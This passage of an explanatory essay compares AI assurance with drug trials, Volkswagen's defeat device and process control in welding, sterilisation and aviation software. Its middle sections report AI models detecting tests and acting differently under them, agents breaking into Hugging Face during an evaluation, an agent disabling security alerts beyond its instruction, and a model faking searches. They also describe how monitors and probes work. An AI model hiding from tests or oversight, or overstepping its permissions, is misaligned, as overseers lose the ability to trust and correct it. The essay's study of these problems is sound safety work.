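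A critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote adds that a doctor knows why she is prescribing lithium and can decide against it if the trials included few patients like hers. Blackman and Veerapen answer that she can also compare her patient with the people in an AI system's training data. That may work for a narrow tool with well-documented data. It would help much less with a foundation model, because its developer may not publish the training data and the difference that matters may be one she would not think to check, such as the wording of a note.

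*The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) accepts the comparison with drugs on medical outcomes, but objects that patients are also entitled to answers about their treatment, and to reasons when doctors have to ration care. Blackman and Veerapen think many arguments of this kind assume that the AI system decides alone. They find the case against black boxes compelling when the system is autonomous, but not when a clinician can overrule it.

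London's comparison is weaker when it comes to change over time. The lithium in a tablet today is the same substance that patients took in the 1970s, so old trials still apply to it, but AI developers replace their models every few months. A hospital can use a fixed version, and OpenAI sells dated versions of its models, but the company also retires models. According to its *Deprecations* page, it gives at least six months' notice for generally available models and less for some variants. If OpenAI retired the version a hospital had tested, the hospital might have to start a trial of the replacement before it had finished analyzing the results of the first trial.

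### A randomised trial in Nairobi

Critics also point out that an accurate tool may not improve anyone's health, because clinicians can misread its advice or ignore it. A trial can test this by comparing patients whose clinicians have the tool with those whose clinicians do not. *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, by Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, reports such a trial at 16 clinics in and around Nairobi between April and July 2025. The clinics belong to a private company, Penda Health. Clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, treat most of the patients. The tool, AI Consult, reads an officer's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal with advice, which the officer can ignore.

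The investigators randomised 103 officers rather than individual patients, because an officer who saw the advice for one patient might remember it when treating the next. The officers knew whether they had the tool, but the patients and the staff who telephoned them afterwards did not. The main endpoint was treatment failure within 14 days, which included unresolved symptoms, emergency care, a missed diagnosis or death. A panel of doctors judged each case without knowing which group the patient was in.

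Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients in the AI group (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 in the control group (2.0%). After the investigators adjusted for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were 23% lower in the AI group, with a 95% confidence interval from 45% lower to 8% higher. The direction presumably reversed because the clinics contributed unevenly to the two groups. At one clinic, for example, 1,088 patients were in the AI group and 401 in the control group, while at another the numbers were 90 and 585. Because the interval includes zero difference, the trial did not show that the tool helped patients. Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) describes the result as a 23% decrease that was not statistically significant, but does not mention that treatment failed for more patients in the AI group than in the control group.

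The investigators had planned for a trial large enough to detect a halving of the failure rate, from 2% to 1%. Bilal Mateen, one of the investigators, told NPR that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. They did find that officers with the tool wrote better notes, with more appropriate diagnoses and treatment plans. An earlier study of AI Consult, covering 39,849 visits, had a similar pattern. Devex's *Africa's AI health moment is here* gives its headline results as 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but the study's paper, *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), reports no significant difference in patients' own reports of their recovery. Better notes may lead to better health, but neither study has shown that they do.

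Agweyu and colleagues conclude that the tool "was safe" but warn that the trial was too small to detect rare severe harms. Reviewers attributed none of the trial's 27 hospital admissions and six deaths to the tool. Even if they would have recognised every such case, the rule of three supports only the claim that the tool seriously harms fewer than about one patient in 1,600. The panel also examined 1,000 pieces of advice that came with red alerts and judged 42 of them at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate.

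AI Consult ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o. The investigators give the version as the "May 2025 release", which cannot be what officers used for the first patients in April. If they meant the version released in May 2024, customers could still use it when the result appeared in June 2026, but OpenAI is due to shut it down on 23 October. If they meant the continually updated version, OpenAI had already shut it down in February. That month OpenAI also removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available to firms that build products on it, according to *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. One of Penda's officers described a recent case in which the tool had helped her, so the clinics apparently still use it, though perhaps with another model. Agweyu and colleagues plausibly expect newer versions to do better, but they did not test this, and GPT-6 Astra did worse than its predecessor in the British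 institute's hacking scenarios.

### What a model's label would have to state

The trial's sponsor, the health charity PATH, announced it as a "Phase 3" trial (PATH, 2025), but it did not end in a drug-style approval. Kenya's medical device regulator had decided that the tool was outside its remit. A label from the regulator could have specified the use fairly precisely, as advice from a particular model with particular instructions to clinical officers at urban clinics, who were free to reject it. Changing the model's instructions might matter as much as changing a drug's dose.

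GPT-4o itself would be much harder to label. Its developer sold it for drafting letters and writing software as well as for medical advice, so there was no single illness, population or endpoint to test. Choosing an endpoint is difficult even within medicine. *A primer on evaluation methods for large language models in healthcare* (2026) describes a trade-off between endpoints that investigators can clearly attribute to the model, such as the quality of notes, and endpoints that matter more to patients, such as deaths, which have many other causes. Agweyu and colleagues say the question of which endpoint would suit a general-purpose tool in a field as broad as primary care is still open.

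Regulators could approve each product for a stated use without approving the underlying model. The company that built the product would write the label, and the clinician would do some of the prescriber's work by deciding when the advice fits the patient. This would work reasonably well for AI Consult, but it would not cover a patient who describes the same symptoms to a chatbot at home, where no prescriber or pharmacist is there to notice that the advice is wrong for her.

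## Components that behave differently when tested

All the tests described so far depend on a component behaving the same whether or not anyone is testing it, an assumption engineers rarely need to state. If it behaves differently, even three billion clean requests show only how it behaves in tests. Engineers usually make tests more relevant by matching the conditions of real use more closely, but that may not help if the component can still detect that it is being tested.

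Most engineered parts behave the same way in tests as in use. A turbine disc, for example, cannot detect that it is on a test stand. Dishonest suppliers can get a product through a test without such detection, as with the adulterated heparin that passed its purity checks or a backdoor planted in software. But a component can change its behaviour during a test only if it can detect the test and respond to it, which became possible in cars once computers controlled their engines.

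### Volkswagen's defeat device

In the official American emissions test, a car stands on rollers in a laboratory while a driver follows a fixed sequence of speeds. Volkswagen equipped nearly half a million diesel cars with software that detected this test (Yacobucci, 2015, *EPA's In-Use Emissions Testing and Volkswagen's "Defeat Devices"*). According to a notice of violation from the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), the signals the software used included the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, how long the engine had been running and the air pressure. On rollers, a car can travel for miles at changing speeds without anyone turning the steering wheel, which hardly ever happens on a road.

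The engine's computer held two sets of settings, called calibrations. One ran the emissions controls fully during the test, and the other reduced them in normal driving. These controls limited nitrogen oxides, which harm the lungs and contribute to smog. Older cars trapped the gases and burned extra fuel to clear the trap. Newer cars injected urea, which helped turn the gases into nitrogen and water. DieselNet's *US EPA, California notify Volkswagen of Clean Air Act violations* reports that all three generations of the cars had a calibration meant to run only during certification tests. The cars met the emissions standard in the laboratory, but on the road they emitted up to 40 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, according to the EPA's *Learn About Volkswagen Violations*.

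The discovery began with a small contract from the International Council on Clean Transportation, a research organisation, to study how European diesel cars performed on American roads. Engineers at West Virginia University, among them Besch, Thiruvengadam and Kappanna (2014), fitted portable measuring equipment to a Volkswagen Jetta, a Volkswagen Passat and a BMW X5. They drove the cars on set routes in California, and took one of them nearly 4,000 kilometres, mostly on highways between California and Washington State. One Volkswagen emitted 15 to 35 times as much nitrogen oxide as the standard allowed, and the other 5 to 20 times, according to WVU Today's *WVU study found elevated levels of emissions from Volkswagen vehicles* (2015). The BMW generally met the standard, so the roads alone could not explain the Volkswagens' high emissions. CAFEE (2019), the university's engine research centre,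 puts the award for the study at about $69,000 and says that serendipity played a major role.

These measurements showed that something was wrong but did not identify the cause. The engineers reported their findings in May 2014, and Volkswagen admitted to the software only in September 2015, after the EPA and California's regulator had demanded an explanation. The EPA then told all carmakers that it was adding tests for defeat devices, according to Fleet Maintenance's *EPA sends Notice of Violation of the Clean Air Act to Volkswagen*.

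The road test worked because the software was written to detect one particular procedure, and a drive with instruments on board gave the engine's computer the same signals as any other drive. The engineers measured the same gases as the laboratory, so they could also compare the result directly with the legal limit. The deception was entirely the work of people at Volkswagen, who wrote the software, knew what it was for and could explain it when the company finally had to.

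### Awareness that nobody programmed

An AI model may learn to recognise tests even if nobody programmed it to or wanted it to. This ability is called evaluation awareness. GPT-6 Astra's remarks about simulations during the British institute's hacking exercises are one sign of it.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published a study that tracked how often a model called o3 wrote that it was being tested during part of its training. At this stage, OpenAI was improving the model's abilities through reinforcement learning, in which developers set a model tasks, score the results and adjust its weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. Safety training had not yet begun. The researchers gave successive versions of the model tests of alignment, meaning whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and checked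 its chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering, for statements that it was in such a test. These appeared in 2% of samples at the start and 20.6% at the end, although the training included no alignment tests.

Bronson Schoen and Jenny Nitishinskaya investigated the cause in a follow-up on OpenAI's research blog, *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026). They use "metagaming" to mean reasoning about how a task is scored or supervised, whether or not the model concludes that it is being tested. Metagaming became more common during the same training, even on tasks where the total amount of reasoning stayed about the same. They suggest that training favours metagaming because it helps a model score well on many kinds of task. This explanation is plausible, but they present it as a hypothesis.

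### Three ways of measuring it

The simplest way to measure evaluation awareness is to show a model the record of a conversation and ask whether it came from a test. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, did this with 12 models and 746 records, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the models would rate the test as more test-like 76% to 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. But the scores depend partly on the method. Questions that worked well on one model sometimes worked badly on another, and all the models rated conversations written by Anthropic's models as more like real use than those written by other companies' models.

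Researchers can also check whether a model raises the subject unprompted in its chain of thought. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues compared both methods on OpenAI's GPT-5.2 in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They included tests for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend, and tests that tempt a model to cheat on its task.

| Source of the conversations | Classified as a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning shows metagaming |
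|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.4% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |
| SWE-Bench, a programming test | 100% | 0% | 29.1% |

The figures in the first column are less alarming than they look because the model mostly relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions, and a person reading the same conversations might have done nearly as well. The figures in the second column are minimums because they exclude any case in which the model noticed a test without mentioning it.

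Anthropic tries to get around this by having an investigator use tools that interpret the model's internal activity. A judge scores each test record from 1 to 10 for evaluation awareness, and a score of 6 or more means that the internal signs of awareness seemed connected to a particular choice the model made. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) quotes the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, the document on testing that Anthropic published with the model. Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43% of records, compared with 36%, 35% and 32% for three earlier models. According to *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (thezvi), OpenAI's card for GPT-6.2 Astra also reports more signs of evaluation awareness than in GPT-6 Astra. *Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the research group Neo Research found evaluation awareness in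 the Chinese models Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model can recognise a test without changing its behaviour. During o3's training, reasoning about supervision became more common in the alignment tests, yet in many of them the rate of misbehaviour rose or stayed about the same. In the finished model, however, OpenAI and Apollo Research found that remarks about being in a test did affect how often it misbehaved.

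A more direct way to look for an effect is to tell the model it is being tested and see what changes. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) used a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut, and in some runs added a line saying the task was part of a benchmark measuring behaviour. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, took it in 57% of runs without the line and 53% with it. peralice calls the work very tentative, because it took only a couple of days and this comparison used a single task. Telling a model about a test may also affect it differently from letting it work that out.

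These results fit the common fear that models behave better in tests than elsewhere, but OpenAI found the opposite in November 2026. Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen compared how often six models respected warnings in a safety test and in similar situations from anonymised records of Codex, OpenAI's programming tool. All six respected them less often in the test, by 10 to 37 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026).

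Hsu and Arnesen think this happened because the models often misjudged what the test was for. A model succeeded 61% of the time when it correctly inferred that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when it inferred that the test was about resisting malicious instructions hidden in the material. It may have done worse in the second case because it treated the warning as one of those instructions. This is only a correlation, and the correct inferences may have come in cases where the warning was clearer. The test cases also matched the real ones only approximately. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which did better in the test tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them.

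Anthropic deliberately produced a stronger case of a model behaving worse when tested. Astral Codex Ten's *Mysteries Of AI Generalization* describes how Anthropic's researchers trained a model on badly designed tasks that rewarded cheating. The model still refused ordinary requests to help with a terrorist plot, but the researchers could get it to comply by telling it that it would be graded and making a grader clearly visible.

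In the Volkswagen case, regulators knew that the laboratory emissions figures were too low. Evidence on AI models suggests that awareness of being tested can make their behavior better or worse, so an evaluator cannot correct for it by discounting every good result. This is why cheema objects to Anthropic's 43%. The figure is some evidence that awareness affected the model's choices, but it doesn't show whether it made them better or worse, or by how much.

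### Building tests from real conversations

One remedy is to remove the signs that distinguish a test from real use. Williams and colleagues took users' conversations with an older model, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and had the new model write the next reply. When they asked GPT-5.2 to classify the resulting conversations, it labelled 5.1% of them as tests, compared with 5.4% of conversations from real use.

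They also checked whether the method predicted what users would later encounter. For kinds of forbidden content that changed in frequency by a factor of at least 1.5 after a release, it predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. Predictions from OpenAI's existing collection of difficult prompts were right in 7 of 13. But for GPT-5.4, the method's estimates across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour were no better overall than assuming that nothing would change. The largest error was for replies in which the model used a web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. The method predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2. Most of the large errors seem to have come from differences between the test system and the real one, and OpenAI says it has since fixed the main suspected cause.

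Models that operate other software are harder to test this way, because the test has to supply whatever the software would have returned. Connecting an unreleased model to live systems could cause the damage the test is meant to prevent. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the company Hugging Face during an evaluation. To avoid this risk, Williams and colleagues had a second AI model imitate the software, with access to the original conversation, a copy of the code and records of earlier responses. When another model was shown a real record and an imitation and asked to pick the real one, it chose the imitation 49.5% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

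This resembles replaying a recorded road journey on the laboratory rollers. The speeds would be realistic, but Volkswagen's software could still have detected that the steering wheel wasn't moving. OpenAI warns that inconsistencies in simulated software can similarly reveal a test, and that newer models are better at detecting them. GPT-5.4's successors may therefore recognize tests that it did not.

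The West Virginia engineers needed only the cars, but outside evaluators of AI lack access to recent conversations, which belong to the developer. When Williams and colleagues used a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024, their estimates were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for OpenAI's own data. That is accurate enough for outsiders to make rough checks, at least on chatbots.

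### Watching models in use

Monitoring a model while people use it is closer to the road test, because the work is real, and it has revealed problems that tests missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built for long tasks that went through the company's usual tests before a limited group of staff began using it. The staff saw new kinds of failure, and OpenAI paused access while it built new tests and added monitoring. In another internal case, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service, and the agent turned off security alerts because it took the instruction to cover them too.

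Emissions instruments only have to measure the gas, while a monitor of an AI model has to judge whether an action was wrong. OpenAI acknowledges that its monitors may miss misbehaviour and that rare failures can take a long time to appear. Monitoring in use also detects a failure only after it has happened, just as the road test came after Volkswagen had been selling the cars for years. A developer can limit the harm by releasing the model to a small group of users first.

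Even in real use, a model may not behave as if nobody is watching. Schoen and Nitishinskaya point out that its good behaviour might depend on whether it infers that it is being monitored. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic considers it possible that its models understand their monitoring better than its researchers realise. The company therefore plans to keep other evidence alongside its behavioural tests. Volkswagen's software, by contrast, could have detected the road test in this way only if its programmers had thought of it first.

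### Reading the model's internals

Researchers can also look for evaluation awareness by recording the numbers a model computes as it processes prompts from tests and from real use. They then fit a simple classifier, called a linear probe, to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that such probes worked better than chance in all six models studied. At the best layer, they would rate a test prompt as more test-like than a real one over 70% of the time. This shows that the models contain information that distinguishes tests from real use, but they might not use it.

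To find out whether a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, researchers can strengthen or suppress the internal pattern associated with tests and run the same test again. Li and colleagues cite several studies in which this changed safety-relevant behaviour. The method resembles comparing laboratory and road results, except that the situation stays the same and only the pattern changes. The result is hard to interpret if the pattern also carries other information, because suppressing it may change more than the model's awareness of the test.

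The equivalent for Volkswagen would have been to read the engine's software. An investigator who found a second calibration could have asked the programmers what it did, but nobody wrote the pattern in an AI model, so its developer cannot give such an explanation. Schoen and Nitishinskaya also warn against using probes to train awareness out of a model, because training might only make the awareness harder to detect. Outsiders seldom have the access this research needs. According to thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI agreed in November 2026 to give some access to four independent assessors, including the company Goodfire, which will analyse the internals of OpenAI's models.

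## Controlling the manufacturing process when the product cannot be checked

Tests and monitoring show what a finished component does. A manufacturer can also offer evidence about how it made the component. This evidence matters most for a special process, a manufacturing step such as welding or sterilising whose result nobody can fully check afterwards. A weld in a reactor can look sound and bear its load for years with a crack inside it. An engineer could find out how strong the weld is by bending it until it breaks, but it could not then be used.

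### Qualifying a weld

An engineer tests a sample weld to avoid destroying the real one. She joins two plates using the metal, filler and temperature she intends to use on the real part, then cuts the joint into strips and bends and pulls them. If the strips hold, her settings become the written procedure, and only welders who have passed their own test may use it. The American code for boilers and pressure vessels lists "essential variables", such as the type of metal, and anyone who changes one has to qualify the procedure again.

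American regulators require similar controls in several industries. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's quality-assurance rules for nuclear plants, Appendix B to Part 50 of its regulations, contain 18 criteria. The ninth requires special processes, including welding, heat treatment and nondestructive testing, to be carried out by qualified people using qualified procedures. Nondestructive testing belongs on this list because an inspector who misses a crack leaves no sign of the mistake. Other criteria require companies to keep records, set aside parts that do not meet requirements and find the cause of any significant problem.

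The FDA long required medical device manufacturers to validate any process whose results they could not fully verify by later inspection and testing. A company validates a process by showing, with documented trial runs, that the process consistently produces what the specification calls for. Since February 2026 the FDA has relied on the international standard ISO 13485, which has an equivalent requirement.

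The FDA's drug rules require companies to validate sterilisation, follow written procedures, and record and justify every deviation. A batch can therefore pass all its tests and still violate the rules because somebody ran the steriliser at the wrong temperature. The company has to control the temperature because the tests cannot reliably detect the harm a wrong one causes.

### What a controlled process can prove

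Sterilisation shows how much process control can add to testing. The standard sterility test for a large batch of injectable vials uses only 20 of them. If one vial in a hundred were contaminated, the batch would still pass about 82% of the time ($0.99^{20} \approx 0.82$). Yet manufacturers commonly aim for no more than one contaminated vial in a million. By the rule of three, they would have to open three million vials and find them all sterile to support that figure by testing.

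They support it by measuring how fast heat kills microbes. At a steady temperature, equal periods of heating kill equal proportions of the microbes still alive. If a vial starts with $N_0$ microbes and it takes $D$ minutes to kill 90% of them, the expected number alive after $t$ minutes is

$$N(t) = N_0 \times 10^{-t/D}$$

Suppose each trial vial holds a million heat-resistant spores and $D$ is one minute. After six minutes, engineers should find about one live spore per vial. After twelve, the formula gives one live spore per million vials.

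The engineers can observe the first six minutes of this curve but not the last six. They rely on a theory that the killing continues at the same rate, and on instrument records showing that each production run stayed hot for long enough. Controlling the process can support a claim that no practical test of the product could support, but only if the theory linking the settings to the result is right.

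### Four failures

In 1955, manufacturers made the new polio vaccine by killing polio virus with formaldehyde. Jonas Salk, who had developed the vaccine, found that the amount of live virus fell at a steady proportional rate, and he calculated how long the treatment should last by wrongly assuming that this rate would always hold. In large-scale production the killing sometimes slowed down, probably because clumps of virus and cell debris shielded some of the virus from the formaldehyde.

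Cutter Laboratories, a Californian company, released batches of polio vaccine that contained live virus. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention attributes more than 250 cases of polio to the vaccine and notes that the batches had passed the required safety tests. The main fault was in the manufacturing process, although Cutter's handling of it may have made matters worse. A jury later found that the company had not been negligent. Cutter had already discarded other batches after finding live virus in them, and the rules did not require it to tell the government. Those batches were evidence that the process did not work consistently, but the government reviewed only the batches that Cutter wanted to sell.

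The process was also inadequate for the titanium fan disc that burst in the tail engine of a United Airlines DC-10 over Iowa on 19 July 1989. Fragments of the disc disabled all three hydraulic systems, and the crew crash-landed at Sioux City. The NTSB counted 111 deaths among the 296 people on board. A hard, brittle spot had formed in the titanium when the supplier melted it. The supplier used two vacuum melts, then an accepted method, but the engine's manufacturer soon changed to three because they left fewer such defects.

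Inspectors had six chances to find the resulting crack with fluorescent dye. At the last inspection, 760 flights before the accident, it was probably about half an inch long. In its finding of probable cause, the NTSB emphasised that United's inspection procedures took too little account of human limitations. An inspector who has examined hundreds of discs without cracks may come to expect none in the next. The melting process could not exclude the defect, and the inspection, itself a special process, failed to catch the crack that grew from it.

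At the Le Creusot forge in Burgundy, which made large steel parts for nuclear reactors, manufacturing records were inaccurate. In spring 2016 the forge's owner, Areva, told the French nuclear regulator, ASN, about irregularities in the files of about 400 parts made since 1965. About 50 of them were thought to be in French nuclear plants. According to ASN, the irregularities included inconsistencies, alterations and omissions in the records of manufacturing settings and test results.

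Some of these files may have described good steel. But for one part of a steam generator at the Fessenheim plant, the forge had cut too little metal off the ingot, so the part could contain steel that should have been scrapped. ASN suspended the generator's certificate in July 2016 and reinstated it in 2018, after further tests and calculations. Customers had relied on the files because they could not check the inside of the steel, so the false entries removed much of their reason to trust a part, even when the entries did not prove it defective.

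The 737 door plug accident is a case of workers not following the process. On 5 January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused doorway, blew out of an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX 9 after take-off from Portland, Oregon. The NTSB reports that seven passengers and a flight attendant, of 177 people on board, had minor injuries. During production, Boeing's workers had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, then closed it without refitting the four bolts that secured it. Boeing's procedure required a record whenever someone removed a part, but nobody made that record, which would have prompted an inspection.

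The NTSB blamed Boeing for failing to give workers the training, guidance and oversight they needed to follow the procedure consistently. Fitting the bolts was not a special process, since anyone could have seen that they were missing before the cabin wall covered them. In *What Boeing's Door-Plug Debacle Says About the Future of Aviation Safety*, written before the investigation finished, Downer found the failure alarming because it was so ordinary. He thinks it may reflect a decline in Boeing's engineering culture, though he cautions against drawing large conclusions from small samples.

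### Controlling how people write software

Software does not crack or vary from copy to copy, so controlling its production mainly means controlling how people design and check it. Developers of aircraft software follow DO-178C, a standard published in 2011. They first ask what would happen to the aircraft if the software failed. The answer determines the software's level, which sets how many objectives they must meet, such as reviewing the requirements or testing every statement in the code. Some objectives require someone other than the person who did the work to check it.

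| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Catastrophic: probable loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 |
| B | Hazardous: serious or fatal injury to a few people | 69 | 18 |
| C | Major: a significant loss of safety margin | 62 | 5 |
| D | Minor: a slight loss of safety margin | 26 | 2 |
| E | No effect on safety | 0 | 0 |

The standard explicitly rules out using its levels to claim a failure rate for the code, even when all 71 objectives are met. Engineers who calculate how often an aircraft will lose a function include failure rates only for the hardware. This is consistent with Butler and Finelli's finding that nobody could measure such low rates for software.

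A small invented example shows what the developers do. Suppose an aircraft has the following requirement:

*While altitude hold is on, warn the crew if the aircraft is more than 200 feet from the selected altitude.*

The developers turn this into a more detailed requirement. Twenty times a second, the software must subtract the selected altitude from the measured one and ignore the sign of the result. If altitude hold is on and the result exceeds 200, it must switch the warning on, and otherwise off. A programmer then writes the code:

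`warning = hold_on && fabs(measured - selected) > 200;`

Here `&&` means "and", and `fabs` removes the sign. The developers record which detailed requirement this line implements and which original requirement the detailed one came from. A reviewer can trace from the original requirement to the code, or from the code back to the requirement, and check that nothing is missing.

The testers work from the requirement rather than the code. With 10,000 feet selected and altitude hold on, they check that the warning comes on at 10,201 feet and stays off at 10,200. They then check that it stays off at 10,201 feet with altitude hold off, and comes on at 9,799 feet with altitude hold on. If the programmer had forgotten to ignore the sign of the difference, the software would pass the first three tests and fail the last.

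The developers also measure structural coverage, which is how much of the code the tests have exercised. For level A they must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The first three tests are enough to show this for the two conditions here, even if the programmer forgot to ignore the sign, so full coverage does not prove that the code is right. It is more useful for finding code that nobody asked for, such as a leftover line that silences the warning during maintenance. Tests based on the requirements would probably never run that line, so the developers would have to justify or remove it.

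Bloomfield and Rushby write that developers must show that the specification meets the requirements, that the code meets the specification, and that anything else in the code does no unacceptable harm. In principle, they write, people can make these three checks with perfect accuracy, whereas deciding whether the requirements are right depends on judgement about the world. If the crew in the example needed a warning at 100 feet but the requirements specified something else, every check would still succeed.

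Bloomfield and Rushby blame mistakes of this kind for modern aircraft accidents, including those of the 737 MAX. They find it notable that none of the accidents came from code that failed to meet its requirements, because the industry uses quite elementary methods, mainly code reviews, automated analysis and testing. The claim depends partly on classification, since an investigator can usually describe a case that the code handled badly as a missing requirement. Even so, it is good evidence that tracing and testing work well for the limited purpose of checking code against its requirements.

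This record also makes later testing more informative. Bloomfield and Rushby treat a careful process as grounds for believing that the software contains no dangerous faults. In their example, an engineer who is 95% confident of this and then sees $n$ hours without a failure can expect about another $10n$ hours without one. If she knew nothing about how the software was made, she would have only an even chance of another $n$. A new type of aircraft might fly 100,000 hours across the fleet in its first year, so 10,000 hours of testing might be enough to begin with. Experience from that year then provides evidence for the next. The argument depends heavily on the 95%, which has to come from the industry's experience with the process.

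### A controlled training run

Training an AI model looks like a special process. Nobody can fully check the result, so it makes sense to control how the developer produces it. A developer can fix and record the training data, the rules for filtering it, the training program, the starting weights, the order of the examples, the size of each adjustment and the type of chip. It can let only qualified staff make changes, and sign the records of the run. These controls would catch many ordinary mistakes, such as using the wrong data file or training the model on questions meant for its final test.

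Keeping the settings fixed is harder when training an AI model. In 2022 researchers at Meta published an account of training OPT-175B, a large language model, in which hardware failures forced at least 35 manual restarts in two months. When the model's error began to grow out of control, the researchers went back to an earlier saved copy, reduced the size of each adjustment to the model and continued. A drug manufacturer that changed its settings in the middle of a batch would have to justify the deviation by showing that the product was unaffected, whereas the researchers could show only that the error had started to fall again.

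Even a training run that went exactly to plan would leave the developer in a worse position than the maker of sterile vials, who knows how heat kills microbes. Developers can predict one overall measure, which is how well a model guesses the next word. OpenAI reported in its GPT-4 technical report (2023) that it had predicted this accurately for the finished model from much smaller training runs, but that some particular abilities were still hard to predict. The average error in guessing words is of limited help to a buyer who wants to know whether a model will give a dangerous drug dose or attack somebody else's computer.

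Trial batches are also less informative for neural networks. An engineer can cut up one weld to learn about the next because welds made in the same way have much the same strength. Alexander D'Amour and colleagues at Google tested a similar assumption for neural networks in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). They trained groups of models that differed only in the random numbers used at the start. The models in a group did about equally well on the standard test, but differed much more on harder material, such as distorted photographs or eye images from an unfamiliar type of camera. A developer could avoid this variation by fixing the random numbers and repeating the run exactly, but that would only produce a second copy of the same model and reveal nothing new about how it behaves.

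No one can trace a requirement into the weights either. Structural coverage also loses its value, as Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer explain in *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*. Every input exercises all the artificial neurons to some degree, so a single test can achieve 100% coverage. In the altitude example, coverage could expose the leftover line of code that silenced the warning, because tests could fail to reach that line. Coverage cannot expose an unwanted response in a neural network this way, because the response has no line of its own.

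Bloomfield and Rushby doubt that their tenfold improvement applies to systems with AI components, because it would require good grounds for 95% confidence that training had left no dangerous faults. Following the training procedure correctly does not provide those grounds.

### Learning assurance in European aviation

EASA, the European Union's aviation regulator, has proposed "learning assurance" to replace the parts of software assurance that do not fit machine learning. It defines the term in a concept paper whose second issue appeared in March 2024. Developers must show, with a suitable level of confidence, that they have found and corrected errors in the learning process. They must also show that the resulting model meets its requirements and works both on new data and under foreseeable disturbances.

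One use of neural networks that EASA has studied is finding the runway in a camera picture. The developers of such a network first state the conditions in which it has to work, including runway types, weather and light. They collect pictures that represent those conditions and check the labels that mark each runway. After training the network, they stop changing it and test it on separate pictures. They must also show that it still performs properly on the aircraft's computer, which may do the arithmetic differently from the machine that trained it. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, the records should let an auditor trace each version of the model back through its training to the raw data.

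Much of the work that DO-178C requires for code thus shifts to the data. If the pictures include no snow-covered runways, a reviewer can notice and ask for some. This is better than testing a finished model without knowing how its developer made it. But a reviewer can ask only for conditions she has thought of, and the network may use a feature of the pictures that nobody considered important.

EASA asks developers to calculate an upper limit on how much worse the network could perform in service than in the tests. In the simplest case, they can use the rule of three, but only if the test pictures are a fair sample of what the camera will capture in flight.

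EASA admits that current technology may not be able to meet some of its objectives. For the most critical applications, EASA did not yet have acceptable ways for developers to show that they had met the objectives. The 2024 paper therefore excludes machine-learning items from the two highest assurance levels, A and B, and limits systems trained on unlabelled data to level D. Developers who cannot explain enough of a model's behaviour may also have to reduce the remaining risk in other ways.

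The FAA has started from individual products. Bezzecchi and colleagues describe a small neural network from Collins Aerospace, where one of them works, that recommends cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins chose it as a low-risk trial at level D, and the pilot decides whether to take the advice. The FAA and Collins agreed on what evidence the company should provide about the design, training data and tests. The network replaces a conventional algorithm that needs more computing power, so the developers could presumably check the network's answers against the algorithm's. Developers of a model that gives medical advice have no such algorithm. The FAA's first approvals will cover only models that stop learning before they enter service.

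None of the European guidance is binding yet. EASA proposed its first AI rules in November 2025, for systems that assist people or work with them under human oversight. Comments closed in March 2026, and AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that EASA had not yet published its responses. A second proposal will apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation. In June, EASA (2026) also released a draft third issue of the concept paper, which extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that may operate with no person present.

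The aviation industry's own standard for machine learning is behind schedule. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation electronics, formed a joint committee in 2019. It is drafting a document (ARP6983 at SAE, ED-324 at EUROCAE) on developing and assuring machine-learning systems. EUROCAE invited comments on a draft in August 2025. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a set of slides from the same month, gave June 2026 as the target for publication. EUROCAE's *WG-114* page now gives 31 December 2026, with supporting documents, including one on reinforcement learning, due in June 2027.

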